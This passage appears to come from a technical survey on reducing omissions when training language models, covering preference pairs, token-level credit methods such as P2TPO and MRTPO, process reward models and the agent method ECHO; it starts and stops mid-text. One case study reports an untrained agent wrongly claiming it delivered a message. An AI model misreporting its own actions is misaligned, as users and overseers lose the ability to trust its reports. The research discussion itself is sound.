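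The researchers then trained the model to give the correct translation a higher probability than the incomplete one. This extra stage came after normal training and took only hundreds of steps, according to *Issue #52* (2019) of a research blog by RWS, a translation company. In human evaluation, the extra training reduced omissions by 38% to 67%, depending on the task.

This is the most direct evidence that contrasting a complete text with a shortened copy reduces omissions. Its main limitation is its age, since the systems were specialized translation models from 2019. RWS also gives only the ratios, so it is unclear how common omissions were to begin with.

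Artificial deletions may also differ from the ones a model makes. Removing "with" from the corrected label gives "Take two tablets food daily", which a fluent model would hardly ever write. Training against it teaches the model little about "Take two tablets daily" and risks the squeezing effect described earlier. Deleting the whole phrase "with food" gives a more realistic error. Developers could check which phrases their model leaves out and delete those.

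Other preference pairs reward completeness but use texts that are not nearly identical. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) builds pairs automatically to reduce omissions and invented content, using a program that links source words to their translations. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to define words with several meanings, pairing its answers with more complete ones from other models. The set had only 116 pairs for 63 words, and the researchers intended it as a demonstration. Little of the text in such pairs cancels in the DPO loss, so training also teaches the style and word choice of the model that wrote the preferred text.

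### The longer text always wins

Yu and colleagues argue that corrections are better training data than rankings because the original and corrected texts differ in little besides the error. This leaves fewer superficial differences that a model could learn instead of the intended lesson, such as a favourite phrase in the better answer. But when a correction only adds text, one superficial difference remains in every pair, because the better text is always longer. A model could rank the pair correctly by choosing the longer text, whether the editor added a necessary warning or a polite closing remark.

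DPO also tends to lengthen outputs when trained on ordinary preference data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this to the loss, which it shows is sensitive to the lengths of the two texts. Its modified version, LD-DPO, improved performance and produced outputs 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. Training only on insertions could lengthen outputs more, since the longer text is preferred in every pair.

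A common precaution is to remove pairs with very different lengths. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding pairs in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. If each word counts as a token, example A would just pass, with six tokens against four, and a 60-word answer with a four-word warning added would pass easily. The filter removes the corrections that add the most text relative to the original answer, but in every remaining pair the longer text is still the preferred one.

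Averaging over tokens reduces the advantage of length but penalizes the shared opening, as the table of weights shows. Methods that reduce the influence of the extra length may instead weaken what the model learns about the missing content, because the inserted text accounts for the entire difference in length.

Adding pairs in which the shorter text is preferred addresses the imbalance more directly. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) describes a set of 20,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from rules that favoured longer outputs. The paper reports better formatting after training on these and 3,000 further pairs, but doesn't isolate the effect of the length rule. Combining such pairs with insertions would balance the lengths, though a model could still learn to add short warnings everywhere.

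More useful pairs are those in which the same insertion makes the response worse. For a medicine that patients can take on an empty stomach, "Take two tablets daily" should win against "Take two tablets with food daily". DPO then raises the probability of "daily" after "tablets" and lowers that of "with", the opposite of its effect in example A. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, neither length nor the phrase predicts the winner.

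*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) applies a similar idea to extracting lists of related clauses from texts. Its rejected lists have missing items, extra items or wrong items in place of correct ones. The developers set the proportion of each type and limit how many items a list may lack or add. A complete list is therefore preferred to a shorter one in some pairs and to a longer one in others.

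## Comparing outputs that include the content with outputs that omit it

Someone has to supply the complete text for a preference pair. But when a model writes several outputs for the same prompt, some may already contain what the others omit. If six of eight labels in example A mention food, the model has already written the words to reward in those six.

Training with one score per output makes only rough use of the contrast between outputs that include the content and outputs that omit it, because every token in an output gets the same advantage. The alternative is to score each required element separately, compare each element's scores across the sample group, and assign the resulting credit to that element's tokens. An output that lacks an element scores zero for it.

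A developer can turn an insertion-only correction into a requirement and score new outputs against it. If the pharmacist adds "with food" to one label, for example, the requirement could be that new labels mention food.

### Why a single total hides omissions

Suppose one answer in example C gives the right dose but omits the alcohol warning, and another includes the warning but gives the wrong dose. Each meets one of the two requirements, so both score 0.5. If the group contains only these two answers, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

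If the developer standardizes each requirement separately, each answer gets +1 for the requirement it meets and −1 for the other. But if the developer then adds these scores and gives the sum to every token, the advantage is zero again. Separate scores help here only if they also go to separate tokens, so that the correct dose gets +1 in one answer and the wrong dose gets −1 in the other.

The warning gets +1 in the answer that includes it. The answer that omits it has no corresponding tokens to receive the −1, and methods differ mainly in how they handle this case.

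### Scoring the missing parts of a page

*P2TPO* (Page-to-Token Policy Optimization) has the most complete treatment of missing elements. The task is to transcribe a page image into text, with formulas in LaTeX and tables in HTML.

For each page, the model writes eight transcriptions. A program splits each one into text, formula and table blocks and aligns them with the blocks of a correct transcription. The alignment allows for missing and extra blocks but preserves the reading order. It matches blocks by content rather than position, so if a transcription skips the second paragraph, its next block still matches the third paragraph of the correct transcription.

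Each matched block gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and a missing block gets 0. Let Q be an output's score for a block, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that block's scores across the group. The block's advantage is

A = (Q − μ) / σ if the scores differ

A = −λ(1 − μ) if they are all the same

Suppose six of the eight outputs contain a table and score 0.9 for it, and the other two omit it and score 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so the table's advantage is (0.9 − 0.675)/0.39 = +0.58 where it is present and (0 − 0.675)/0.39 = −1.73 where it is missing. If all eight omit the table, the scores are tied at zero and each output gets −λ, which is −0.1 by default.

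The next table shows how these numbers change with the size of each side.

| Outputs that include the element (score 0.9) | Advantage where it is present | Advantage where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 | |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | | −0.10 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger number. A model that usually omits the table therefore receives strong credit when it includes the table, which is useful for content the model rarely writes.

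In the middle rows, the advantages would be the same if every output that includes the element scored 0.3 instead of 0.9, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. A poor table can still get a negative advantage when other outputs have better ones. If five outputs score 0.9, one scores 0.5 and two omit the table, the advantages are +0.72, −0.33 and −1.63. Training then discourages including a poor table, though much less than omitting one.

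This comparison needs the zero score. The paper's base variant compares only the outputs that contain a block. In the first example, the six tables tie at 0.9, so each gets an advantage of zero, and the two omissions are assigned no advantage. The variant therefore accounts for whether the table is present only through the score for the whole page.

In the full method, a token's final advantage is by default 80% page-level advantage, which is the same for every token in the output, and 20% block-level advantage. The block-level advantage of −1.73 for a missing table therefore adds only −0.35 to the final advantage, and the −0.1 for a table that every output omits adds −0.02.

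### Two routes for the penalty

The method treats a missing block differently from missing words inside a block that is present.

If the whole block is missing, its negative advantage goes to "boundary tokens" in the output. Several tokens can share the penalty, but their shares must add up to one, so a missing table adds −1.73 in total before the 20% weighting, however long the table is.

When a block is present, every token in it, including the first, gets the block's advantage. A table of 50 tokens at +0.58 each receives 29 in total, so the positive side of the comparison is much larger. That total overstates the table's effect, because an update barely changes tokens that are easy to predict once the table has begun.

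To find words missing inside a block, the program compares the block with its reference token by token. It marks inserted and substituted tokens as errors. Where reference text is missing, it marks the next token in the output, or the block's last token if nothing follows. The right-hand rule in translation is nearly the same, but it marks an added end token when the omission is at the end.

These marks redistribute the block's existing advantage among its tokens without changing the total, so they don't create a penalty by themselves. More of the advantage goes to the marked tokens when it is negative and to the correct ones when it is positive.

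Suppose a paragraph of 20 tokens lacks one phrase in the middle, so the program marks one token. At the default settings, the tokens receive these multiples of the block's advantage:

| Token | If the block's advantage is negative | If it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| The marked token after the gap | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Each of the other 19 tokens | 0.6 | 1.03 |

The method gives a large penalty for a missing phrase only when the paragraph did worse than its counterparts in the other outputs. The marked token, which follows the missing phrase, gets −8.1 in a block with an advantage of −1 but +0.5 in a block with an advantage of +1. If all eight paragraphs lack the phrase and score 0.9, they tie, each has an advantage of −0.01, and the marked token gets −0.08 before the 20% weighting.

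The method also redistributes credit only in blocks that score at least 0.8, because it is meant for small defects in otherwise accurate text. If the score falls with the share of missing words, a short block can easily score below 0.8. The label in example A is missing two of six words and would score 0.67, so the program would give the same advantage to all four remaining words.

### What the transcription experiments found

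The main experiment started from Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that had already learned the task from 700,000 pages. The researchers trained it with each method for 100 updates and repeated every setting five times. They tested the resulting models on six benchmarks with 13 splits, such as clean scans, tilted pages and photographs of screens.

The full method had a higher average score on every split than all four methods that assign one advantage per output, including GRPO. Its lead over the best of the four ranged from 0.19 to 1.56 points out of 100. On OmniDocBench, a varied collection of documents, the full method scored 93.12, compared with 92.25 for GRPO and 92.17 for the model before this training. The extra calculations added about 0.2% to the time per update.

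To test the penalty for missing blocks, the researchers kept the zero scores in the group comparison but didn't apply the negative advantages to any token. Outputs that contained the block still received positive credit. The version with the penalty did better on 11 of 13 splits. On OmniDocBench, it scored 93.12, compared with 92.86 for the version without the penalty. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.23 for each version).

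Seven of the 13 splits use pages from OmniDocBench or new captures of those pages, so the splits are not independent tests, and the 11 of 13 result is weaker evidence than it looks.

The evidence for the small penalty on ties is weaker still. The method did better with the penalty on only eight of 13 splits, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 29% of the time even if the splits were independent. This test also covers ties between blocks that are present but imperfect, so it doesn't isolate the case where every output omits the element.

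Two further controls tested whether it matters where credit goes within a block. One assigned the larger weights to random tokens, and the other rotated them along the block. Correct placement beat random placement on 12 splits and rotated placement on 10. Random placement beat an even spread on only 2 splits, so uneven weights alone were not enough. But both controls moved the credit for wrong, extra and correct words along with the credit for omissions, and neither changed the penalty for whole missing blocks. The results therefore support accurate placement in general, but they don't show that credit for omissions belongs on the next token.

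The paper also reports omission rates on OmniDocBench, which few studies of token credit do. In the table, "missing blocks" is the share of reference blocks missing from the output, and "missing characters" is the share of characters missing from the text blocks that the output includes.

| Version | Score | Missing blocks | Missing characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares only blocks that are present | 92.48 | 1.09% | 6.72% |
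| Adds zero scores, the penalty for missing blocks and the penalty on ties | 92.84 | 1.01% | 5.59% |
| Adds redistribution inside blocks | 92.56 | 1.08% | 5.99% |
| Adds both (full method) | 93.12 | 0.95% | 5.53% |

The full method's share of missing blocks was about an eighth lower than the base variant's, and its share of missing characters was about a sixth lower. The paper doesn't report how much these rates varied between runs, and the comparison doesn't include GRPO. The base variant was missing only about 1% of blocks, so there was little room for improvement.

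Most of the drop in missing characters came with the change in row two, which wasn't meant to reduce them. Once that change was in place, marking the token after the gap lowered the rate only from 5.59% to 5.53%. One possible reason is the penalty on ties, which applies to an imperfect paragraph even when all eight outputs make the same mistake.

No experiment assigned the penalty for an omission to the end token instead of a neighbouring token. Comparing the two choices would be more informative for example C, where the end token is better in theory, than for a page with a fixed reading order.

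### From page elements to checklists

Transcription is an unusually easy case because the reference contains the exact text in the right order. The missing text is also in the image given to the model, so when a penalty lowers the probability of the model's choice, the correct continuation is likely to be among the alternatives. The researchers warn that repeated passages, mistakes in the reference, and several valid ways to write the same content can still cause alignment errors.

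Open-ended answers have no such reference, but a developer can use a checklist or rubric instead. In example C, one item might be "warns against drinking alcohol". A judge scores each answer 1 or 0 on each item, and the program standardizes each item's scores across the answers. If two of eight answers contain the warning, those two get +1.73 on that item and the other six get −0.58.

This comparison handles flexible positions well when it assigns positive credit. If one answer has the warning after the dose and another has it at the end, each gets credit for the warning where it appears, and neither is penalized for placing it differently from the other.

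However, standardizing each item separately amplifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight answers lack the warning, but the judge wrongly accepts "Ask your doctor about interactions" in one of them. That answer gets +2.65 for the item, the highest value possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38. If the judge had scored all eight correctly, none would have received credit for the item. This is a realistic risk because the verifiers in earlier experiments often accepted answers that lacked the required claim.

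Like other completeness rewards, a checklist can encourage a model to add warnings whether or not they apply. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses this with pairs of prompts that differ in a relevant fact. Each prompt has its own rubric, so the judge credits the content only where the facts in the prompt require it.

To check that an answer contains the facts, *MetaRubric* also describes turning them into multiple-choice questions for a separate model that reads the answer. It excludes questions this model can answer correctly without reading it, so a correct choice is evidence that the answer contains the fact. Both rewards apply to the answer as a whole, so this method improves the detection of omissions but doesn't identify which token to penalize.

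### Labelling the words that meet a requirement

To reward the warning itself, a program has to find it in the answer. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a discriminator to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how relevant each token is to a given requirement. The token's reward is this estimate, made negative if the output doesn't meet the requirement.

A language model labels the discriminator's training data using fixed rules. If an output contains something forbidden, the model marks the offending words. If the output contains a required element, the model marks the words that supply it. If a required element is missing, the model marks every token as irrelevant.

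If the discriminator gives every token zero relevance, the reward for an omission is −1 × 0 = 0 at every token. The paper gives the example of a requirement to begin with "My Answer:". The discriminator gives those words high relevance when the output includes them, but gives every token low relevance when the output begins with "Answer:" instead.

This rule is a consistent way to avoid blaming any individual word. The method still penalizes the incomplete output through a second component, the usual advantage for the whole output. Omissions therefore receive the same uniform penalty as in GRPO, and only outputs that meet the requirement get more precise credit.

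The method then standardizes the token rewards within each output by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which can unintentionally give negative values to words that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose the label "Take two tablets with food daily" meets the requirement to mention food, with a relevance of 1 for "with" and "food" and 0 for the other words. After standardization, "with" and "food" get +1.41 and the other four words get −0.71. The positive advantage for the whole label may or may not offset these negative values.

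For an incomplete label, equal rewards at every token leave nothing to redistribute, but a real discriminator rarely gives equal values. If it gives "Take", "two" and "tablets" a relevance of 0.01 and "daily" 0.02, the formula, which divides by the standard deviation, gives +0.58 for each of the first three words and −1.73 for "daily". The results would be the same if the relevance were 0.90 for "daily" and 0.10 for the others. Adding a constant to the standard deviation would reduce this amplification, as would skipping outputs whose relevance is low everywhere.

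Across several tests of instruction following, the method satisfied all of a prompt's requirements about 2.5 percentage points more often than the best versions with only one reward per output. On one test, IFEval, the share of prompts fully satisfied was 85.2% with token weights from the discriminator, 83.0% with equal weights and 70.4% with random weights. These tests count missing elements together with forbidden words, wrong formats and wrong lengths, so they don't show how much the method helped with omissions.

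*CriPO* (2026) also adjusts token advantages for rubrics, including medical ones. According to its analysis, the adjustments protect facts, numbers and connecting words that help an answer meet a criterion, so they apply to words the answer already has. Adjusting grammatical function words should help less, according to the analysis, because they mean little in isolation. But such a word can determine whether the model omits something. In example A, the label mentions food only if the model chooses "with" after "tablets".

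### Replaying an output without one requirement

The model being trained can also be used to identify the relevant tokens, without a discriminator. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), which looks for the places where information about a requirement would have changed what the model wrote next.

The model writes an output as usual. A program then feeds this output back to the model twice, once with all the requirements in the prompt and once with one of them removed. The program compares the model's two probability distributions for the next token at every position. The relevance q is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

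Each token receives the requirement's advantage multiplied by a weight:

w = (1 − β) + β × q / (average q in the output)

With the default β of 0.5, every token keeps at least half of the uniform advantage, and the rest depends on the token's relevance. The weights average 1, so the output's total advantage stays the same.

Unlike the discriminator, this procedure can assign high relevance to a token next to a gap. Suppose the requirement in example A is to mention food. With that requirement in the prompt, the model would write "with" after "Take two tablets" 70% of the time and "daily" 20% of the time. Without it, the figures would be 10% and 60%. If the remaining probability is split between "each" and the other tokens as in the table below, the distance at that position is 0.54.

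| Next token after "Take two tablets" | Requirement in the prompt | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| "with" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "daily" | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "each" | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The end token may also be relevant, because a model that knows about the requirement might add "with food" after "daily". With invented values of 0.05, 0.02, 0.05, 0.54 and 0.34 for the four words and the end token, the weights are 0.63, 0.55, 0.63, 1.85 and 1.35. "Daily" gets about three times the penalty of "Take", and the end token gets about twice the penalty of "Take". This weighting doesn't require anyone to mark the gap or choose whether to penalise the neighbouring token or the end token.

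Zhai and colleagues checked where relevance falls in 192 outputs from each of two models, using simple requirements that a program can verify, such as a title or a closing phrase. A required closing phrase held about 40% of the relevance but made up 4% of the tokens. When an output violated a requirement, the relevance moved to where the missing content should have been. For example, it moved to the opening token when an output lacked the required quotation marks around it. The missing "My" in the discriminator's example is the same kind of omission, but relevance there was low everywhere.

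The localization was far from exact, because most of the relevance for violated requirements fell outside the part of the output that the checker examines. That part held 18% of the relevance in one model and 7% in the other, which was still two to five times its share of the tokens.

When the output never addresses a requirement, the replay marks the points where the model would have been more likely to address it. In example C, those could be the start of the answer, the end of the dose instructions and the end of the answer. The penalty would be spread over the tokens at all these points, including correct tokens. The result is closer to the estimates from the model's own continuations than to the best attainable score, because it depends on what the model tends to write.

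The method also depends on the model responding to the requirement. If the model ignores a request for a warning, removing that request from the prompt may hardly change its predictions. Because the formula divides by the average relevance, small differences could again determine the weights, although half of the advantage would remain uniform. The researchers list this condition as a limitation.

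The replay produces a distribution in which "with" has a probability of 0.70, but MRTPO uses only its distance from the other distribution. It penalizes "daily" without training the model towards "with". On-policy self-distillation, a related method, trains the model to match the predictions it makes when given extra information. Zhai and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than MRTPO on every database-query test, even though self-distillation used full reference solutions. Those tests measured whether queries returned the right result, so the ranking could be different for omissions.

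### How much the replay helped

The natural comparison for MRTPO is GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately but gives every token the same sum of those rewards. On IFBench, whose requirements were not in the training data, two models trained with MRTPO satisfied all of a prompt's requirements in 38.8% and 38.9% of cases, compared with 36.4% and 35.7% with GDPO. On another test, the second model scored slightly lower with MRTPO (53.5%) than with GDPO (55.3%).

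One result, from a tool-calling task, comes close to a test of omissions because outputs had to include certain tags that the untrained models often failed to produce correctly. After ten training steps, a small model trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. The other methods caught up later, so MRTPO's advantage was mainly speed. Tags are also a simple kind of missing content, because they are the same in every output and the prompt can specify them exactly.

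The assignment of weights to particular tokens also mattered in these experiments. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens of each database query output, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's 71.6%. With one set of weights for all rewards together, average accuracy was 72.6%.

All the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test training with rewards from a language-model judge, which most open-ended checklists would need. Clear text for each requirement should be enough to run the replay, but a vague item such as "is suitably cautious" might change predictions throughout an answer without showing where a warning belongs.

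### When every output omits the item

All of these comparisons work best when at least one output contains the missing content. In example C, if the model includes the warning only 5% of the time, a group of eight outputs will usually lack it.

MRTPO does nothing for an item that every output omits, because equal scores make the item's advantage zero and the program skips the replay. GDPO's separate item scores also give a zero advantage in this case. The discriminator's labels assign nothing to a missing element in any group.

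*Using Experience Twice* (2026) describes a different way to combine replay with the group advantage. It compares replays with and without a whole set of criteria, then adds a correction to each token's advantage. Because it adds the correction instead of multiplying by it, a token could in principle receive credit even when the group advantage is zero.

When all eight outputs omit the element, P2TPO's penalty of −0.1 also keeps some training signal, but it is a quarter of what the same omission would get if one output had included the element. The smaller penalty is a sensible precaution because a penalty alone moves probability mostly to text that was already likely, which in a medical answer may be a polite closing remark.

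An editor's correction can fill this gap. If the developer adds the corrected answer to the group as a ninth output, the warning gets +2.83 and each of the eight incomplete answers gets −0.35. The update formula is meant for outputs the model wrote itself, so the developer would have to account for the added one, for instance by training on it as an example to imitate. Mixing the correction with the model's outputs would combine the editor's knowledge of what is missing with evidence of where the model tends to omit it, but none of the experiments here tested this.

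## Skipped steps in reasoning and in agent actions

In example A, the editor only adds "with food" to the label, and the other words are already correct. But when a step is missing from a solution or from an agent's actions, the next step may also be wrong because it depended on the missing one. In example B, a refund is the right action for a verified customer, but the agent issued it without having verified the customer.

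Not every gap has this effect. A student who solves 2x + 6 = 10 can skip 2x = 4 and write x = 2, because the answer follows from the line above and a reader can fill in the subtraction. But suppose the student solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x and writes x = 3. The division is valid only if x isn't 0, and the student never checked, so the answer misses the solution x = 0. If the problem had stated that x is positive, the same two lines would have been a complete solution.

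Proofs are usually easier to repair than actions. The student can complete the solution by adding the case x = 0 at the end. But if the agent verifies the customer only after the refund and finds an impostor, the money may be gone.

An unjustified step can also turn out well. If the customer was genuine, the refund reaches the right person and an agent rewarded only for the outcome gets full reward, so only checking the steps can reveal the omission.

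### A low score for the next step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A missing step gets no score, so the omission can show up only as a low score for a later step, usually the next one.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what comes before. By this definition, "x = 3" is wrong because it doesn't follow from x² = 3x alone, while "x = 2" is fine despite the skipped line. The definition separates harmful gaps from harmless ones, whereas the right-hand rule for text marks the token after every insertion. Penalizing the refund is also easier to defend than penalizing "daily", because the refund was itself a mistake at that point.

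Each label in the paper applies to the whole solution up to that step, so in example B every label from the refund onwards is "faulty". Penalizing only the step where the label changes would leave the payment confirmation unpenalized.

In practice, a process reward model may not give the next step a low score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, where even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first decisive error. Steps after a gap may be especially prone to this because they can look right in isolation, as in the example above, where x = 3 is a solution.

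### Tests with missing steps

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models detect different kinds of faulty steps. GPT-4o introduced the errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems. One category, "prerequisite sensitivity", covers missing premises, assumptions and conditions, such as the unchecked division by x. Its 756 solutions average 12.7 steps, about 2.5 of which count as errors. As in other process supervision, the labels apply to the steps present.

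The table compares this category with two others. The score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets about 50.

| Evaluator | Missing prerequisites | False statements | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81.6 | 84.8 | 80.2 |
| Average of 14 process reward models | 54.4 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 60.9 | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 60.3 | 73.7 | 50.4 |
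| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 68.2 | 63.0 |

Every model in the table did worse on missing prerequisites than on false statements. Some process reward models accepted most steps, including incorrect ones. ReasonEval-7B, for instance, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of incorrect ones.

In an extension of the benchmark to science, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 75.5 on missing prerequisites in biology and 73.1 in chemistry, but process reward models averaged only 52.6 and 54.0. All of these models are now old. The human scores come from only 50 examples per category, and DeepSeek-R1's come from a subset of 394 problems across all categories.

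Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested newer models on solutions with a valid answer but faulty reasoning. In some solutions, they removed an essential step. In others, they shuffled the steps, removed a premise from the problem, or used circular arguments. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the fault.

The best of the nine models, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4% of the faulty solutions, while GPT-5 caught 51.6%. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems but did poorly at noticing missing steps. The researchers found similar failures in process reward models.

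Part of the explanation seems to be that the models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. A grader that can supply the missing step may not notice that the solution lacks it. In one example of circular reasoning, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks after crediting the student with an equation the student had never written.

The 195 human participants caught 74.5% of the faulty solutions overall but were close to chance on missing steps, perhaps partly because people disagree about what a solution needs to spell out. A reader who can easily fill a gap might reasonably consider the solution complete, although the models were told that such solutions were flawed.

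### Missed corrections by agents

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, developed a method called ECHO (Error-Chain-Aware Optimization) for agents that use software tools. During training, a separate language model acts as a judge and assigns one of four labels to actions that created, continued or repaired an error:

- A new error breaks a requirement that the agent could have met with the information it had.
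- An inherited consequence continues an earlier error before the agent could have noticed it.
- A missed correction leaves a visible error unrepaired.
- A successful correction repairs a visible error, and the tools' results confirm the repair.

An agent has missed a correction only if something was already wrong, the agent's context contained the evidence, and the agent failed to make a feasible, permitted response. The judge has to identify that response, including the tool or reply and any necessary details. Asking the user for clarification counts if the user could resolve the problem.

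In one case, an agent tried to activate a car's cruise control and received an error message with the instruction to start the engine first. It repeated the call. The missing step was to start the engine or explain the problem to the user, but the penalty falls on the repeated call because the agent made it in place of that step.

The judge first reads the full record to find candidate errors. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, using only what the agent could see when it took each one. At this stage the judge doesn't have its earlier suggestions or the later events, so it can't count it as an error that the agent ignored information that arrived afterwards.

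A missed correction is narrower than a skipped step. In example B, if the agent's instructions include the identity check, issuing the refund without it is a new error because nothing had gone wrong before. Suppose the refund tool then returns a warning that the customer is unverified, with an option to cancel. Confirming the payment anyway is a missed correction. If cancellation is impossible and no other permitted response would help, the judge does not label the confirmation. ECHO can therefore penalize the original omission, but not as a missed correction.

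### One consequence, two responsible actions

The refund and the confirmation both contribute to the same loss, so charging each in full would count that loss twice. ECHO assigns each requirement a weight ω, with all weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the weight by a severity s, which is 1/2 for reversible harm and 1 for irreversible harm, then divides the result among the n responsible actions:

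share = (1 − ζ) × ω × s / n

ζ is the fraction that ECHO withholds when the source of the problem is uncertain. Suppose the refund task has four equally important requirements, so ω is 0.25, and confirming the payment makes the loss irreversible, so s is 1. If the record is clear, ζ is 0 and each of the two actions receives 0.125. The total is 0.25, the same as if one action had been responsible. Assigning the full 0.25 to each action would give 0.50.

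This division applies only to the shared consequence. ECHO also directly penalizes each distinct faulty decision, so two bad decisions can still receive a larger penalty than one. It combines the shared and direct penalties, increases the result somewhat if the error spread to other requirements, and limits the total for each attempt.

Splitting the loss equally is only a convention. Diao and colleagues point out that a single failed attempt doesn't show whether correcting one of two errors would have prevented the failure. If cancelling could have fully undone the refund, assigning the loss by the best attainable score would place all of it on the confirmation.

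ECHO also caps an agent's reward for fixing its own error at half the penalty for causing it, so the agent can't gain by skipping a step and doing it later.

ECHO adds penalties and rewards for individual actions to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt. If every attempt in a group skips the identity check and fails, the usual advantage is zero, but ECHO can still penalize the refund. ECHO doesn't train the agent to imitate the response that the judge identified as feasible, so the agent still has to discover the missing step itself.

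### What ECHO achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 92 retail and airline tasks from τ²-Bench. The table shows the models' percentage scores on six tool-use benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B | Best other 4B method | ECHO 4B | Qwen3 8B | Best other 8B method | ECHO 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 25.38 | 38.89 | 41.24 | 28.88 | 43.70 | 49.17 |
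| BFCL-v4 | 38.61 | 52.92 | 53.71 | 41.58 | 55.72 | 56.91 |
| τ-bench | 33.44 | 48.78 | 50.77 | 36.65 | 49.10 | 50.59 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.83 | 33.05 | 35.81 | 26.44 | 40.16 | 40.56 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.89 | 68.24 | 76.36 | 59.74 | 68.85 | 74.42 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 55.28 | 63.33 | 62.46 | 60.00 | 60.70 | 60.08 |

ECHO had the best score on five of the six benchmarks at each size. The competing methods come from separate projects, so differences in training data may explain part of its lead.

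In a fairer comparison, where only the rewards differed, the 8B model scored 9.51 points higher on τ²-Bench and 8.76 points higher on BFCL-v3 with ECHO than with a reward for the final outcome alone. Penalizing only the first error was the best simple alternative on τ²-Bench, scoring 2.77 points below ECHO. On BFCL-v3, penalizing every error was the best simple alternative, scoring 4.42 points below ECHO.

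Removing any of four parts of the method lowered the scores on both benchmarks. Scores fell most without the separate assessment of what the agent could see, and least without the limit on rewards for repairs. Assigning the full consequence to every responsible action also made the results worse. No experiment removed only the missed-correction label, so its contribution is unknown.

The case studies include examples of the trained model completing a step that the original model skipped. After a message failed to send, the original Qwen3 model turned on cellular service but did not resend the message, then incorrectly reported that it had delivered it. The model trained with ECHO resent the message and received a new message identifier. The researchers present these cases as illustrations, not as evidence of how often such improvements occur.

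### Filling gaps before training

Another approach repairs the training data before the model learns from it. Experts often leave out steps they find obvious, so a model that imitates their solutions can learn to skip steps too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these omissions "thought leaps" and introduces CoT-Bridge, a model that finds them and writes the missing steps.

To train CoT-Bridge, the researchers took detailed mathematical solutions with at least six steps and removed one to three steps from most of them, always keeping the final step. The model learned to identify each gap and restore the missing text. The researchers left about 20% of the solutions complete so that the model would also learn when to add nothing.

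The researchers then used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps in two large collections of solutions and trained other models on the original and expanded versions. The table shows these models' accuracy, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Trained model | Collection | Original solutions | Gaps filled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaMathQA | 33.09% | 34.44% | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NuminaMath | 43.87% | 49.74% | 5.87 |
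| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MetaMathQA | 42.55% | 45.91% | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | NuminaMath | 52.87% | 56.26% | 3.39 |

The largest average gain depends heavily on one competition test, AMC23, where accuracy rose by 15.63 points. The average gain on the other five tests was 3.9 points. The researchers also reported a 3.1% improvement when they used solutions with the gaps filled in to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

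As a control, the researchers generated extra steps at random positions. With Qwen2.5-Math, this raised the averages by 1.82 and 0.64 points, well below the gains from filling detected gaps. With Llama, the average barely changed on MetaMathQA, but on NuminaMath the random steps raised the AMC23 score by 13.75 points, almost as much as CoT-Bridge did. Some of the benefit there may therefore have come from adding more explanation rather than from where it was added.

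This method credits the inserted steps through imitation and penalizes nothing. In example B, a developer could remove the identity check from complete records, train a model to restore it, and use that model to repair other records. But the model could invent a check that never took place, which would be acceptable in a demonstration written for training but not in a log of what an agent did.

### Training on a replacement step

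CoT-Bridge repairs solutions that other people or models wrote, whereas *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intervention Training, which corrects a model's own failed attempts. The model receives its faulty solution and a correct reference solution, finds the first wrong step, and writes one replacement. The researchers then discard the rest of the original attempt.

They tested the replacements on 334 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. They sampled 32 continuations for each problem from each of three starting points.

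| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct opening and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Correct opening only | 31 | 0.07% |
| Correct opening and the replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |

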